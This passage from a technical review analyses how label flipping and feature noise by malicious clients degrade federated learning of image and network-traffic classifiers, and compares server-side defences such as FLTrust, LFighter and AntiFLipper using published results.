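Medical images give similar results at low noise. In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), which outlines teeth on X-rays, Gaussian noise improved the results of federated, centralised and purely local training. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) adds low-resolution images from other data owners to a small set of sharp photographs of skin lesions. Noise with a standard deviation of 3% or 8% of the brightness range made the added images less useful, but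 training with them still gave better results than training without them. Shrinking the images after adding the noise probably averaged some of it away.

### Experiments with strong noise

Strong noise on all of a client's images does more damage. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) added noise with $\sigma = 1$ to rescaled images at 30% of clients and tested on clean data. Tahmasebian and colleagues also corrupted 30% of clients, using the clipped uniform noise described above. The table gives FedAvg's accuracy in both studies.

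| Study and setting | Data | No noise | 30% of clients noisy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues, all clients every round | CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 7.0 |
| | FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 74.0% | 72.4% | 1.6 |
| | Fed-ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 68.3% | 53.3% | 15.0 |
| Tahmasebian and colleagues, same 10 clients every round | CIFAR-10 | 70.25% | 67.51% | 2.7 |
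| | Fashion-MNIST | 91.15% | 89.25% | 1.9 |
| | MNIST | 99.29% | 92.08% | 7.2 |
| Tahmasebian and colleagues, 10 of 100 clients per round | CIFAR-10 | 69.22% | 63.27% | 6.0 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 91.68% | 89.08% | 2.6 |
| | MNIST | 99.32% | 80.12% | 19.2 |

The drop in accuracy on FEMNIST is smaller than the spread across Kirilenko and colleagues' three runs, so it may be chance. The drop on skin lesions is worse than it looks. Another method they tested scored 49.1% both with and without noise, which suggests that it always predicted the most common class. If so, FedAvg under noise scored only about four points higher than a model that ignores the image.

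The MNIST results are odd, because handwritten digits are the easiest of these tasks and 70% of the clients still held clean ones. Lost data can't plausibly explain the 19-point drop. Tahmasebian and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum on MNIST, a hundred times their rate on CIFAR-10, which could have made training unstable. Client sampling probably added to the problem, because when the server draws 10 of 100 clients and 30 are malicious, at least half of the ten are malicious in about 14% of rounds. But Fashion-MNIST used the same learning rate and sampling and lost only 2.6 points, so neither explanation is complete.

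### Is the damage only lost data?

One experiment suggests that clients with noisy features can do about as much harm as clients that contribute nothing. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022), two of ten clients altered every CIFAR-10 image they held. For each image, they picked a random pixel 600 times and multiplied its colour values by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Because the picks can repeat, this changes about 44% of the pixels. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 80.4%, compared with 1.01 points when two clients instead returned the global model without training it.

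That loss is not a fair estimate of what pixel noise does in general, because Valadi and colleagues adjusted the strength of each attack until accuracy dropped by 1 to 1.5 points or their detector caught a third of the poisoned rounds. The later, larger noise experiments also had different results.

Kirilenko and colleagues' own aggregation rules reduce the weight of clients that look unreliable. With the same noisy clients, the best of these rules reached 82.7% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on skin lesions. Since the honest clients' data were good enough for those scores, averaging in the noisy models accounts for at least 5.2 of the 7 points FedAvg lost on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of the 15 it lost on skin lesions. Early stopping may explain part of this loss, since training ended after five rounds without progress on validation data and noisy updates can make progress uneven.

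Three mechanisms could make a noisy client worse than an absent one.

**Normalisation statistics.** Many image networks use batch normalisation, in which a layer divides each signal by its typical spread. The network stores running estimates of the spread for use at test time, and in many systems the server averages these estimates along with the weights. For example, a simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. If pixels have variance 1 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the filter's output on clean images has a variance of 0.2. Adding independent noise with $\sigma = 1$ to each pixel raises this variance by 2, to 2.2.

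With 30% of the weight on noisy clients, the averaged variance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.8, four times the clean value of 0.2. The network then divides by a spread twice as large as it should be, so edges in clean test images come out at half strength. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels would be affected much less, because independent noise largely cancels in an average. This would fit Kirilenko and colleagues' results, since networks of the kinds they used for CIFAR-10 and skin lesions normally contain batch normalisation, while their network for handwritten characters is a plain one. They did not test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways. For example, classifying skin lesions may depend more on faint texture.

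Feature noise can make the shared layers drift. A client whose images are all noisy can reduce its loss by learning filters that smooth the image, and over many local steps it may lose features that are useful only for clean images. The server then averages this client's filters into the shared model. Freezing the backbone, as *Federated Art Chase* did in its label-flipping runs, would prevent this drift.

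Drift could also help explain why Scott and colleagues saw no harm. Each of their noisy clients kept at least 40% of its images clean, so every local model still had to work on clean images. Kirilenko and colleagues' noisy clients had no clean training images at all. The noise may also have differed in strength, but this is hard to check because Scott and colleagues do not give the pixel scale for their $\sigma$. A good test of the drift explanation would spread the same noisy images over all the clients in some runs and gather them at a few clients in others.

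Feature noise could do more harm to a class when noisy clients hold most of its examples. If they held 64% of Fashion-MNIST's 6,000 shirts, the same share as the three attackers held of the circles in *Federated Art Chase*, about 2,100 clean shirts would remain. None of the labels would be wrong, so the formula still predicts "shirt" for a clean shirt, but the model would have less to learn from. It could also learn to treat grain as a sign of a shirt, which would leave it with weaker evidence for clean shirts. The experiments above average over classes, so they would not show such a loss.

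### Network traffic

The evidence for tabular data is weaker than for images. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) altered the features of 1% of the examples in a network-traffic dataset and reported an accuracy of about 96%. But it altered the test data too, so this figure doesn't show how well the model classifies clean traffic. The linear formula predicts little damage at 1% anyway, since even noise with ten times a measurement's variance would shrink that measurement's weight by only about 9%.

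### Random noise and deliberate perturbations

Random noise has to be strong to do much because it points in no particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if a random change to the image has length $L$, only about $L/\sqrt{3072}$, or $L/55$, of it lies along any one direction to which the model is sensitive. An attacker who knows the model, or can train a similar one, can put the whole change into that direction. The change can then be too faint for a person to notice, and its effects add up over many examples instead of cancelling. But this attack takes far more knowledge than the blind, one-time corruption considered here.

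Some published attacks lie between these extremes. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) corrupts between 10% and 90% of the images in one class, keeping their labels, by using a generative network to blend in features of another class. Unlike random noise, this moves each image towards a particular wrong class. The small noise patterns that Nguyen and colleagues mention as backdoor triggers also differ from random noise, because every poisoned image carries the same pattern.

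## Is it worse to corrupt the labels, the features or both?

In combined noise, the malicious client adds random values to each image and independently gives it a random wrong label. Although this corrupts both the features and the label, it may do less harm on images than random label flipping alone, because the wrong labels are attached to images unlike those that users submit.

### How noise can weaken a wrong label

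The one-step formula for feature noise also gives the effect of a wrong label on a clean image's scores:

$$\Delta z = r\,(e_c - \tilde p)\,(\tilde h \cdot h + 1),$$

where $c$, the label the client trains on, can now be wrong. Suppose that the attacker labels a shirt "coat", and consider how this changes the scores of another, clean shirt. The overlaps $\tilde h \cdot h$ between the two shirts' embeddings are invented for illustration.

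| Training example, labelled "coat" | Prediction (shirt, T-shirt, coat) | Overlap with the clean shirt | Change in "shirt" score | Change in "coat" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean shirt | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 10 | −7.7$r$ | +9.9$r$ |
| Noisy shirt | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 2 | −1.2$r$ | +2.1$r$ |

The wrong label moves "coat" up relative to "shirt" by 17.6$r$ when the image is clean and by 3.3$r$, less than a fifth as much, when it is noisy. Most of the difference comes from the overlap, since a noisy shirt resembles a clean shirt less than another clean shirt does.

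Over many rounds, the effect depends on whether honest clients hold similar images. Wrong labels on clean images conflict with honest clients' labels for images like those in the test set, and the model converges to a compromise between the two. If noise hides the image, honest clients have no similar inputs whose labels could conflict with the wrong ones. As with feature noise alone, the model learns the mix of labels for such inputs, and the updates from those inputs then average to zero.

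The pooled-label formula can express this if the poisoned share varies with the input. Let $f(x)$ be the density of inputs like $x$ in the honest clients' data and $g(x)$ their density in the malicious clients' data. Among all the examples that look like $x$, the poisoned share is

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\beta\, g(x)}{(1-\beta)\, f(x) + \beta\, g(x)}.$$

If the attacker changes only the labels and all clients hold similar data, $f$ and $g$ are equal and $\beta(x)$ is $\beta$. Adding noise lowers $g(x)$ at clean images. The table gives $\beta(x)$ at a typical clean input, assuming that $\beta = 0.3$ and that each input has several independent features with bell-shaped distributions.

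| Noise variance relative to the feature's own variance | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.03% | Practically 0% |

With many features, even moderate noise makes a corrupted input easy to tell apart from a clean one. With a single feature, corrupted and clean inputs overlap however strong the noise is. Combined noise should therefore lose much of its effect on images but less of it on tables with few columns.

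The calculation also shows how combined noise relates to the two simpler attacks. Without feature noise, it is the same as random label flipping. If the feature noise hides the image completely, a random label is no less related to the input than the correct one, so combined noise has the same effect as feature noise alone. As the feature noise gets stronger, the harm should shift from that of label flipping towards that of feature noise.

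### When the argument fails

Mild noise is the simplest exception. In the top row of the table, 28–30% of the examples around a clean input are still poisoned, so the noise protects the model from almost none of the wrong labels.

The argument also assumes that the network can treat noisy and clean images separately, but both pass through the same layers. To fit random labels on noisy images, a client has to memorise the images one by one, which may change filters that clean images need. The noise also distorts the averaged batch normalisation statistics, whatever the labels are.

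Earlier work suggests that when a network trains on noisy data, the first half of its layers stays similar to those of a cleanly trained one. If so, the damage from combined label and feature noise could be limited. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity as a premise for its detector but doesn't test it for combined noise.

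Small honest datasets also weaken the protection, because $\beta(x)$ depends on how many honest examples lie near $x$. If malicious clients hold 90% of a class's examples, $\beta(x)$ is 77% in the middle case of the table, with ten features and noise as large as the natural variation. The honest clients' few examples are also the only useful data the model has for that class.

### Experiments with several attacks

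A direct test would compare random flipping, feature noise and combined noise at the same clients. Raza and colleagues ran all three, along with label swapping, on heartbeat recordings in five classes and on movement-sensor data for 14 everyday activities. They used three clients, one of them malicious, and launched a different attack in each round. They chart the model's accuracy after one round and describe the damage as significant, but give no accuracy figures that would rank the attacks.

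The reported numbers come from a detector. An auditor model, trained on a clean public dataset, examines the inner activations of each client's model and flags those that look abnormal. The share of activations it flags measures how unusual the client's model is, not how much harm the client does.

| Client's training data | Activity data, share flagged | Heartbeat data, share flagged |
|---|---|---|
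| Honest | 10–24% | 10–22% |
| Random wrong labels | 100% | 100% |
| Combined noise | 94.5% | 100% |
| Feature noise | 91.0% | 100% |
| Swapped classes | 81.2% | 47.7% |

On the activity data, combined noise falls between label flipping and feature noise, as the argument predicts. But the two honest clients' scores differ by up to 13.5 points within a round, so a gap of 5.5 points means little. On the heartbeat data, all three scores are at the maximum, so they can't be ranked. Swapping scores low there because the attacker swapped only two of the five heartbeat classes, compared with ten of the 14 activities.

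Accuracy figures exist for wrong labels and noisy features separately. The most useful are in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used three tasks, which were CIFAR-10, the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They corrupted 30% or 50% of the clients and ran each setting with five random seeds. Depending on the setting, each corrupted client shuffled the labels among its own examples, gave all its examples the same randomly chosen label, or kept the labels and added strong Gaussian noise to the pixels. In the Shakespeare task, clients in the noise setting shuffled half of the input characters instead.

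*Federated Learning Under Attack* compares random label flips with altered features on two network-traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW, when one of ten clients is malicious and corrupts between 1% and 25% of its records. Kirilenko and colleagues corrupted 30% of clients, using wrong labels in some runs and pixel noise in others, but report accuracy only for the noise runs.

The table shows FedAvg's test accuracy in percent. In cells with two figures, the first is for shuffled labels and the second is for a single label per client.

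| Study and data | Corrupted clients | No corruption | Wrong labels | Corrupted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ngai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 73.6 | 61.2 / 65.0 | 73.8 |
| | 50% | 73.6 | 47.0 / 51.8 | 73.6 |
| Li, Ngai and colleagues, FEMNIST | 30% | 82.1 | 61.9 / 70.2 | 79.9 |
| | 50% | 82.1 | 39.7 / 48.5 | 78.3 |
| Li, Ngai and colleagues, Shakespeare | 30% | 53.8 | 52.0 / 52.1 | 51.9 |
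| | 50% | 53.8 | 47.7 / 41.9 | 50.4 |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 84.5 | Not reported | 77.5 |
| *Federated Learning Under Attack*, CIC | 1 of 10, 1% of its records | 96.8 | 4.3 | 96.4 |
| | 1 of 10, 4% of its records | 96.8 | 94.9 | 86.1 |
| | 1 of 10, 25% of its records | 96.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| *Federated Learning Under Attack*, UNSW | 1 of 10, 1% of its records | 80.3 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
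| | 1 of 10, 20% of its records | 80.3 | 18.0 | 46.8 |
| | 1 of 10, 25% of its records | 80.3 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

Only comparisons within a row are safe, because the studies use different networks, numbers of rounds and shares of corrupted data. Even within a row, the amounts of label and feature corruption are hard to match. A label is either right or wrong, so the share of wrong labels is a natural measure, but feature noise can have any strength. It can look harmless or serious depending on the strength a study uses.

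### Wrong labels did more harm on images

In the image experiments by Li, Ngai and colleagues, wrong labels did more damage than noisy pixels. With half the clients corrupted on CIFAR-10, shuffled labels lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, while pixel noise did not lower it at all. The noise was strong, with a spread about three times that of the CIFAR-10 pixels, although the researchers then squeezed the values back into the original range.

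Their results also show that the noisy clients were more useful than absent ones. The researchers tested their own rule, which gives little or no weight to clients whose loss is much higher than the others'. With the labels corrupted at half the clients, it reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a rough estimate of what the honest half could reach alone. Plain FedAvg reached 73.6% with half the clients noisy, so those clients seem to have added three or four points. The same estimate implies that about 23 of the 26.6 points lost to shuffled labels came from the harm those labels did to the model, and the rest from losing the affected clients' correct data.

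Adding pixel noise to the clients with shuffled labels would test the argument about combined noise. If the noise separates the wrong labels from the clean images, CIFAR-10 accuracy should rise. With 30% of clients corrupted, it could recover up to 12 points, though probably less, since neighbouring pixels are similar and broad shapes remain visible through the noise. Li, Ngai and colleagues did not run this combination.

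Li, Ngai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result conflicts with that of Kirilenko and colleagues, who lost seven points to pixel noise at 30% of clients. The difference fits the batch normalisation explanation. Li, Ngai and colleagues describe a plain network with three convolution layers and no normalisation, while Kirilenko and colleagues used a ResNet-9, which normally has batch normalisation layers. On FEMNIST, where both used plain networks, the losses were similar, at 2.2 and 1.6 points. The CIFAR-10 runs also differ in how clients' data varied and when training stopped, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

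The pooled-label formula does not explain the damage from wrong labels. With 30% of CIFAR-10 clients corrupted, under both label attacks the right label makes up about 73% of the pool and each wrong label about 3%. By the formula, the model should keep its answers and the two attacks should do equal harm, but FedAvg lost 12.4 points to shuffled labels and 8.6 to single labels.

The losses were larger where clients made more passes over their data in each round. With shuffled labels at 30% of clients, FedAvg lost 20.2 points on FEMNIST, where clients made 20 passes, 12.4 on CIFAR-10, where they made five, and 1.8 on Shakespeare, where they made one. A client can learn shuffled labels only by repetition, which may explain this. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the FEMNIST figure is unreliable because its standard deviation across seeds was 21 points.

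On Shakespeare, wrong labels were not clearly worse than corrupted inputs. With 30% of clients corrupted, each of the three corruptions caused a loss of 1.7 to 2.0 points. At 50%, corrupting labels did more harm on average, but the 12-point average loss from single labels had a standard deviation of 16. Feature noise also did serious damage in some of the image experiments described earlier, such as a 15-point loss on skin lesions. The ranking on CIFAR-10 therefore does not always hold.

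### Unusual updates are not always harmful

Kirilenko and colleagues tested label noise by giving 30% of clients random wrong labels for 50% or 80% of their examples. They report the reliability score, from 0 to 1, that the server gave each client, but not the accuracy of the resulting model. The server calculated this score in two ways, which gave conflicting results for the clients with wrong labels.

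One method scores each client's reliability by comparing its update with the median of all the updates. Scores fell close to zero by round eight for clients with 80% wrong labels and by round fifteen for clients with 50% wrong labels. Clients with noisy pixels kept scores of 0.15 to 0.2, compared with about 0.3 for clean clients. Wrong labels therefore moved updates further from the median than pixel noise did.

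The other method tests each client's model on a small clean dataset held by the server. Clients with wrong labels stayed at 0.15 to 0.25, because their updates still reduced the error on clean data early in training. This makes sense for random flips. When a client flips 80% of its labels among ten classes, 20% of its shirt images keep the label "shirt" and each wrong label gets only about 9%, so the data still favour the right answer even though the client's update looks unusual.

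The scores in *Using Anomaly Detection* measure how abnormal a client looks to a detector. A client can look highly abnormal and do little damage, so ranking by these scores can't replace ranking by lost accuracy.

### Two studies that rank the attacks differently

In *PPFPL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe feature and label attacks as having a similar effect. They tested 20 clients on three image datasets, with each client holding about three of the ten classes. In the main comparison, four malicious clients corrupted all their data, either altering the features at random or giving every example a random wrong label.

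The finding provides little evidence about FedAvg, which was run only without an attack. In the paper's own system, each client sends a prototype for each class, the average embedding of its examples of that class, instead of a whole model. Random features make each prototype an average of meaningless embeddings, while random labels make it an average of embeddings from many classes. Neither kind of prototype represents its class clearly, so both attacks should have similar effects.

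Honest clients in this system also rely mostly on their own data. Their accuracy stayed high when 60% or 80% of the clients were malicious, so the two attacks look similar partly because neither lowers accuracy much.

Two older defences in the same study did much worse than unattacked FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the skewed data or the defences themselves, because adding attackers made little difference. When the malicious share rose from 20% to 30% under the feature attack, at the same skew, one defence fell from 57.8% to 57.1% and the other from 39.5% to 37.8%.

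Contrary to the CIFAR-10 results, *Federated Learning Under Attack* finds feature poisoning more effective than label flipping. Its accuracy figures don't support any ranking, because they don't change consistently with the poisoning rate. On CIC, label flipping left the model at 4.3% accuracy when the attacker corrupted 1% of its records, 96.8% at 3% and 3.2% at 10%. One percent of one client's records is only a thousandth of the pooled data, which can't plausibly turn a working detector into one that is almost always wrong.

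More likely, the detector never learned much. Without an attack, the average client loss was 0.64 on CIC and 0.68 on UNSW, close to the 0.69 of a two-class model that gives each class a probability of 50%. The highest and lowest accuracies on CIC, 96.8% and 3.2%, also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if about 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class and the model gave every record the same answer. Even a small change in training could then switch that answer.

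The study's success rates are also a problem. For label flipping, the study reverses all the test labels and measures accuracy against them, so the success rate is roughly the model's error rate. A label-flipping attack therefore can't have both high accuracy and a high success rate, the combination the study counts as stealthy. For feature poisoning, the reported success rate stays close to the accuracy, for example 96.3% and 96.4%, or 86.2% and 86.1%. This could mean that the model classifies the altered test records about as well as the normal ones, which would suggest that the alteration did little.

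### Choosing features and labels together

Corrupting both the features and the labels at random is a weak attack, partly because most noisy images end up far from anything a user would submit and the effects of random labels tend to cancel out. An attacker who chooses features and labels to fit each other avoids both problems. Corrupting both is therefore expected to do less harm than corrupting the labels alone only when the corruption is random.

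*PoiCGAN* (2026) proposes altering features and labels jointly. It argues that attacks which keep the correct labels usually have low success rates, because the altered features are not distinctive enough for the model to learn. It also argues that changing only the labels makes the malicious client's model visibly abnormal, and that the effect of such attacks varies with the choice of classes.

### Can data do as much as a false update?

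Researchers often consider data poisoning weaker than model poisoning, and Wei and colleagues report the common belief that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions the reverse also holds. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps its own model $\theta_n$ and a penalty ties it to a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

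$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n R(\rho, \theta_n),$$

where $L_n$ is the client's loss on its own data $D_n$ and $R$ grows with the distance between the client's model and the shared one. In a gradient attack, a malicious client ignores its data and sends the server any gradient it likes.

The theorem states that for any such attack there is a dataset that has nearly the same final effect on the shared model when the client trains on it as the protocol requires. The remaining difference can be as small as one wishes. The main conditions are:

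- The system must offer a learning guarantee. If honest clients supply enough data, their own models must, with high probability, end up close to the models they want, whatever data the other clients supply.
- The false gradients must settle towards a fixed value as training goes on.
- The penalty must have a suitable form, such as the squared distance between the two models.

The theorem depends on the learning guarantee. A system that lets honest clients teach it whatever their data support must give a malicious client the same power, because the server can't tell honest data from malicious data. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression can meet the guarantee. They also use the theorem to show that known limits on defending against false gradients apply to data poisoning. No training rule can fully protect the shared model from either attack when clients' data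 differ greatly.

The theorem doesn't contradict the example of Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which no choice of data can turn a gradient of 0 or 1 into 50. Their example concerns the gradient of one function at one moment, while the theorem concerns the end of training and lets the malicious client use as many training examples as it needs.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary FedAvg, which trains a single shared model. One model can't match the wishes of clients that disagree, so the learning guarantee doesn't hold. The theorem also proves only that a suitable dataset exists, and an attacker who flips labels or adds noise at random doesn't try to find one. The harm a false update could do therefore can't be used to estimate the harm these simple strategies do.

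## Can the server limit the damage?

A server that never sees the training data can use only the clients' updates to limit the damage. It can try to detect the updates that come from corrupted data and exclude them, or it can keep every update and combine them with a rule that limits how far a few clients can move the model. The success of either approach depends on how much malicious updates differ from honest ones, and how much honest updates differ from each other.

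### The trace each strategy leaves

Relabelling an example from $y$ to $c$ adds a fixed term, $(e_y - e_c)h^\top$, to its final-layer gradient, which changes only the rows for those two classes. Summing these changes over the client's examples gives each strategy's effect on that gradient in one training step. The table assumes that the client has equal numbers of examples in ten classes and corrupts every example the strategy targets. In the table, $\bar h_c$ is the average embedding of the client's examples of class $c$, and a common factor of one-tenth is omitted.

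| Strategy | Rows that change | Change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, shirt to T-shirt | 2 | Shirt row $+\bar h_{\text{shirt}}$, T-shirt row $-\bar h_{\text{shirt}}$ |
| Swap, shirt and T-shirt | 2 | Shirt row $\bar h_{\text{shirt}} - \bar h_{\text{T-shirt}}$, T-shirt row the reverse |
| Ring permutation, $y$ to $y+1$ | 10 | Row $c$: $\bar h_c - \bar h_{c-1}$ |
| Random flips | 10 | Row $c$: $\bar h_c - \tfrac19\sum_{j\neq c}\bar h_j$ |
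| Feature noise | 10 | No fixed form, since both the errors and the embeddings change |

One-way relabelling and swaps leave a trace in only two rows. Random flips change every row, so no pair of classes stands out, but their trace is longer because the client relabels ten times as many examples as in one-way relabelling. If the class embeddings had equal lengths and no overlap, the trace of random flips would be about 2.4 times as long as that of one-way relabelling, and the trace of a ring permutation about 3.2 times as long.

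Feature noise leaves no such pattern, because the labels are correct and no row points the opposite way from the honest clients' rows. The noise instead lowers the model's confidence on grainy images and changes the embeddings and, in networks with batch normalisation, the stored statistics. An honest client with a dirty camera lens would send much the same update. The detector in *GShield* removes "low-quality" updates along with malicious ones.

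*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* directly measures how one-way relabelling changes a client's update. One client trained a ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, twice on its share of CIFAR-10, first with correct labels and then with every cat relabelled as a dog. The table compares the two updates.

| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, cats relabelled | Angle between them |
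|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Final layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Rows for cat and dog | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| The other eight rows | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

An angle above 90° means that the two updates partly oppose each other, as in the rows for cats and dogs. In the whole update, the difference nearly disappears, but that figure may exaggerate how hard the attack is to detect. The whole update is about 4,800 times as long as its final-layer part, whereas the ratio would be about 47 if all parameters changed by similar amounts. Something other than ordinary weight changes, perhaps the running totals that batch normalisation keeps, probably dominates the whole update.

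### Separating updates by their principal components

Tolpegin and colleagues based a defence on this trace. The server keeps only the weights in each update that feed the output of one suspected source class. It collects these weights over many rounds, rescales them and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Projecting the weights onto the first two directions gives a two-dimensional plot with one point per update. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for every class.

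With 2% to 20% of clients malicious, the maps for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST showed two separate groups, even though they pooled 190 rounds of training. At 2%, one client in 50 is malicious and supplies only about 19 of roughly 950 points. The groups separate here because the data were IID. Honest clients make roughly similar updates to the row for the source class, and malicious clients move it in the opposite direction, so the difference between the two groups is the largest source of variation.

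The procedure produces a plot, and someone then has to decide which group to block. Tolpegin and colleagues report no detection rates and no accuracy for a model trained with the defence. They rely instead on their finding that a model recovers once malicious clients leave.

Skewed data can make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. An honest client with no shirt images still has a positive error for the class "shirt" on all its images, so its update lowers the shirt score, just as an attacker's does. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, the output-layer rows for the source and target classes still separated honest from malicious clients on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, while the whole update did not. When each client held a single digit and some relabelled their 7s as 1s, the malicious updates were very close to those of honest clients that held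 only 1s.

The defence in that paper, which later work calls LFighter, automates the choice that Tolpegin and colleagues leave open. In each round, the server picks the two classes whose rows have the largest gradients and splits the clients into two groups by those rows. It then discards the smaller or more tightly packed group, assuming that attackers with the same aim send similar updates. When clients hold one class each, the server chooses the number of groups based on the data and compares groups that share a dominant class.

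### Comparing updates with a small clean dataset

FLTrust, a defence from 2021, gives the server its own evidence about what a good update looks like. The server holds a small set of correctly labelled examples, the root set, and in each round trains a copy of the global model on it. Call the resulting update $\Delta_0$. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between $\Delta_0$ and client $k$'s update $\Delta_k$, the server's trust in that client is

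$$\max(0, \cos\theta_k), \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}.$$

An update has trust 1 if it points in exactly the server's direction and trust 0 if it is at a right angle to that direction or beyond. The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, then averages them, weighted by trust.

In an example with two parameters, suppose that the server's own update is (2, 0).

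| Client | Update | Trust | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4) | 0.60 | (1.20, 1.60) |
| Malicious | (5, −12) | 0.38 | (0.77, −1.85) |

The plain average of the two updates is (4, −4), which is dominated by the longer, malicious update. FLTrust's weighted average is (1.03, 0.25), which points in nearly the same direction as the server's update. FLTrust ignores dataset sizes, so a client can't gain weight by claiming to hold a lot of data. Caps on dataset size also address this problem.

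*Federated Art Chase* tested FLTrust on the circle-to-donut attack with a root set of 1,000 sketches kept from the central training stage, and the ASR fell from 12.6% to 0.8%. FLTrust never excluded a client, because all ten had positive trust in every round. Trust averaged 0.41 for honest clients and 0.23 for the three malicious ones. These weights lowered the malicious share of the average from 34.3% to 19.0%. Rescaling the updates to equal length must have helped too, since the malicious clients held most of the circles and could no longer send longer updates than the others. The test was also mild, because FedAvg had already classified most circles correctly.

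FLTrust gave almost no protection when all ten clients relabelled their circles, because trust scores can only shift weight from worse clients to better ones. The ASR was 97.8%, the same as with FedAvg, and passed 80% in round 9 instead of round 7. At least 64% of each client's data were clean, so every poisoned update still pointed in broadly the same direction as the server's update and kept a trust score of about 0.23.

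### Asking clients how well the model fits their labels

Many operators lack clean labelled data, since federated learning is meant to keep data with the clients. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) instead has each client test the global model on its own data before training and report, for each class, how many examples it has and how many the model classified correctly. A client with flipped labels reports poor accuracy, because the model's correct answers count as errors.

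An honest client whose data consist mostly of hard classes also reports poor accuracy. In runs without attackers on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, a server that judged clients by raw accuracy excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy collapsed to 16.3%. AntiFLipper therefore compares each report with what the client's class mix would predict. If $a_j$ is client $j$'s reported accuracy, $\pi_{jk}$ the share of its examples with label $k$ and $\hat A_k$ the model's accuracy on class $k$ across all reports, the server computes the residual

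$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\hat A_k.$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of trousers and 60% of shirts, and a client's data are 80% shirts and 20% trousers. The predicted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%, and an honest client would report about that. If the client swaps the two labels, it appears to hold 80% trousers, so the predicted accuracy rises to 84%. The model almost never mistakes a shirt for trousers, so the reported accuracy is close to zero and the residual is about −0.8.

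The server also compares the direction of each client's final-layer update with the median of all updates. It uses both signals to compute a trust score, which accumulates over rounds and sets the client's weight. The server can exclude a client with six warnings, but it never excludes more than 40% of clients. The correction for class mix worked as intended in the runs without attackers, where AntiFLipper excluded no honest client at $\alpha = 0.1$.

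In the main test, 8 of 20 clients swapped all their labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) and trained a ResNet-18 for three epochs per round. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three seeds. Multi-Krum, one of the older rules, averages only the updates closest to their neighbours.

| Defence | IID | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
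| Median | 62.9% | 57.9% | Not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 72.9% | 60.8% | Not tested |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 41.6% |
| FLTrust, 100 clean images | 63.1% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 72.0% | 49.1% |

On IID data, LFighter and Multi-Krum did about as well as AntiFLipper. At $\alpha = 1$, the results of LFighter and Multi-Krum varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points. AntiFLipper excluded all the attackers, by round 15 on average, and no honest clients. LFighter found only 46% of the attackers. It looks for two conspicuous classes, but this attack makes all ten conspicuous.

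The 2.8-point lead over FLTrust, the best rival at $\alpha = 1$, is weak evidence of how FLTrust performs as designed. FLTrust's published code also rescales the batch normalisation statistics, which caused numerical failures in all three runs. A corrected version had no failures but reached only 57.8%. One hundred images may also be too few to give a reliable direction for 11 million parameters. *Federated Art Chase* used ten times as many images and trained only 12,810 parameters.

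The defence had little or no benefit against weak attacks. When the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, FedAvg reached 73.6% and AntiFLipper 72.1%. Excluding the attackers also removed their correct labels, which helped the model more than the wrong labels harmed it. When 10% of clients were malicious and flipped all their labels, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

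AntiFLipper has a more serious weakness under strong skew. If attackers hold most of a class, their own reports set the accuracy that the server expects for it, which hides their shortfall. At $\alpha = 0.1$, AntiFLipper still found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs when they reported honestly. When they reported results from testing the model on their original labels, it found one of 24, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than FedAvg's.

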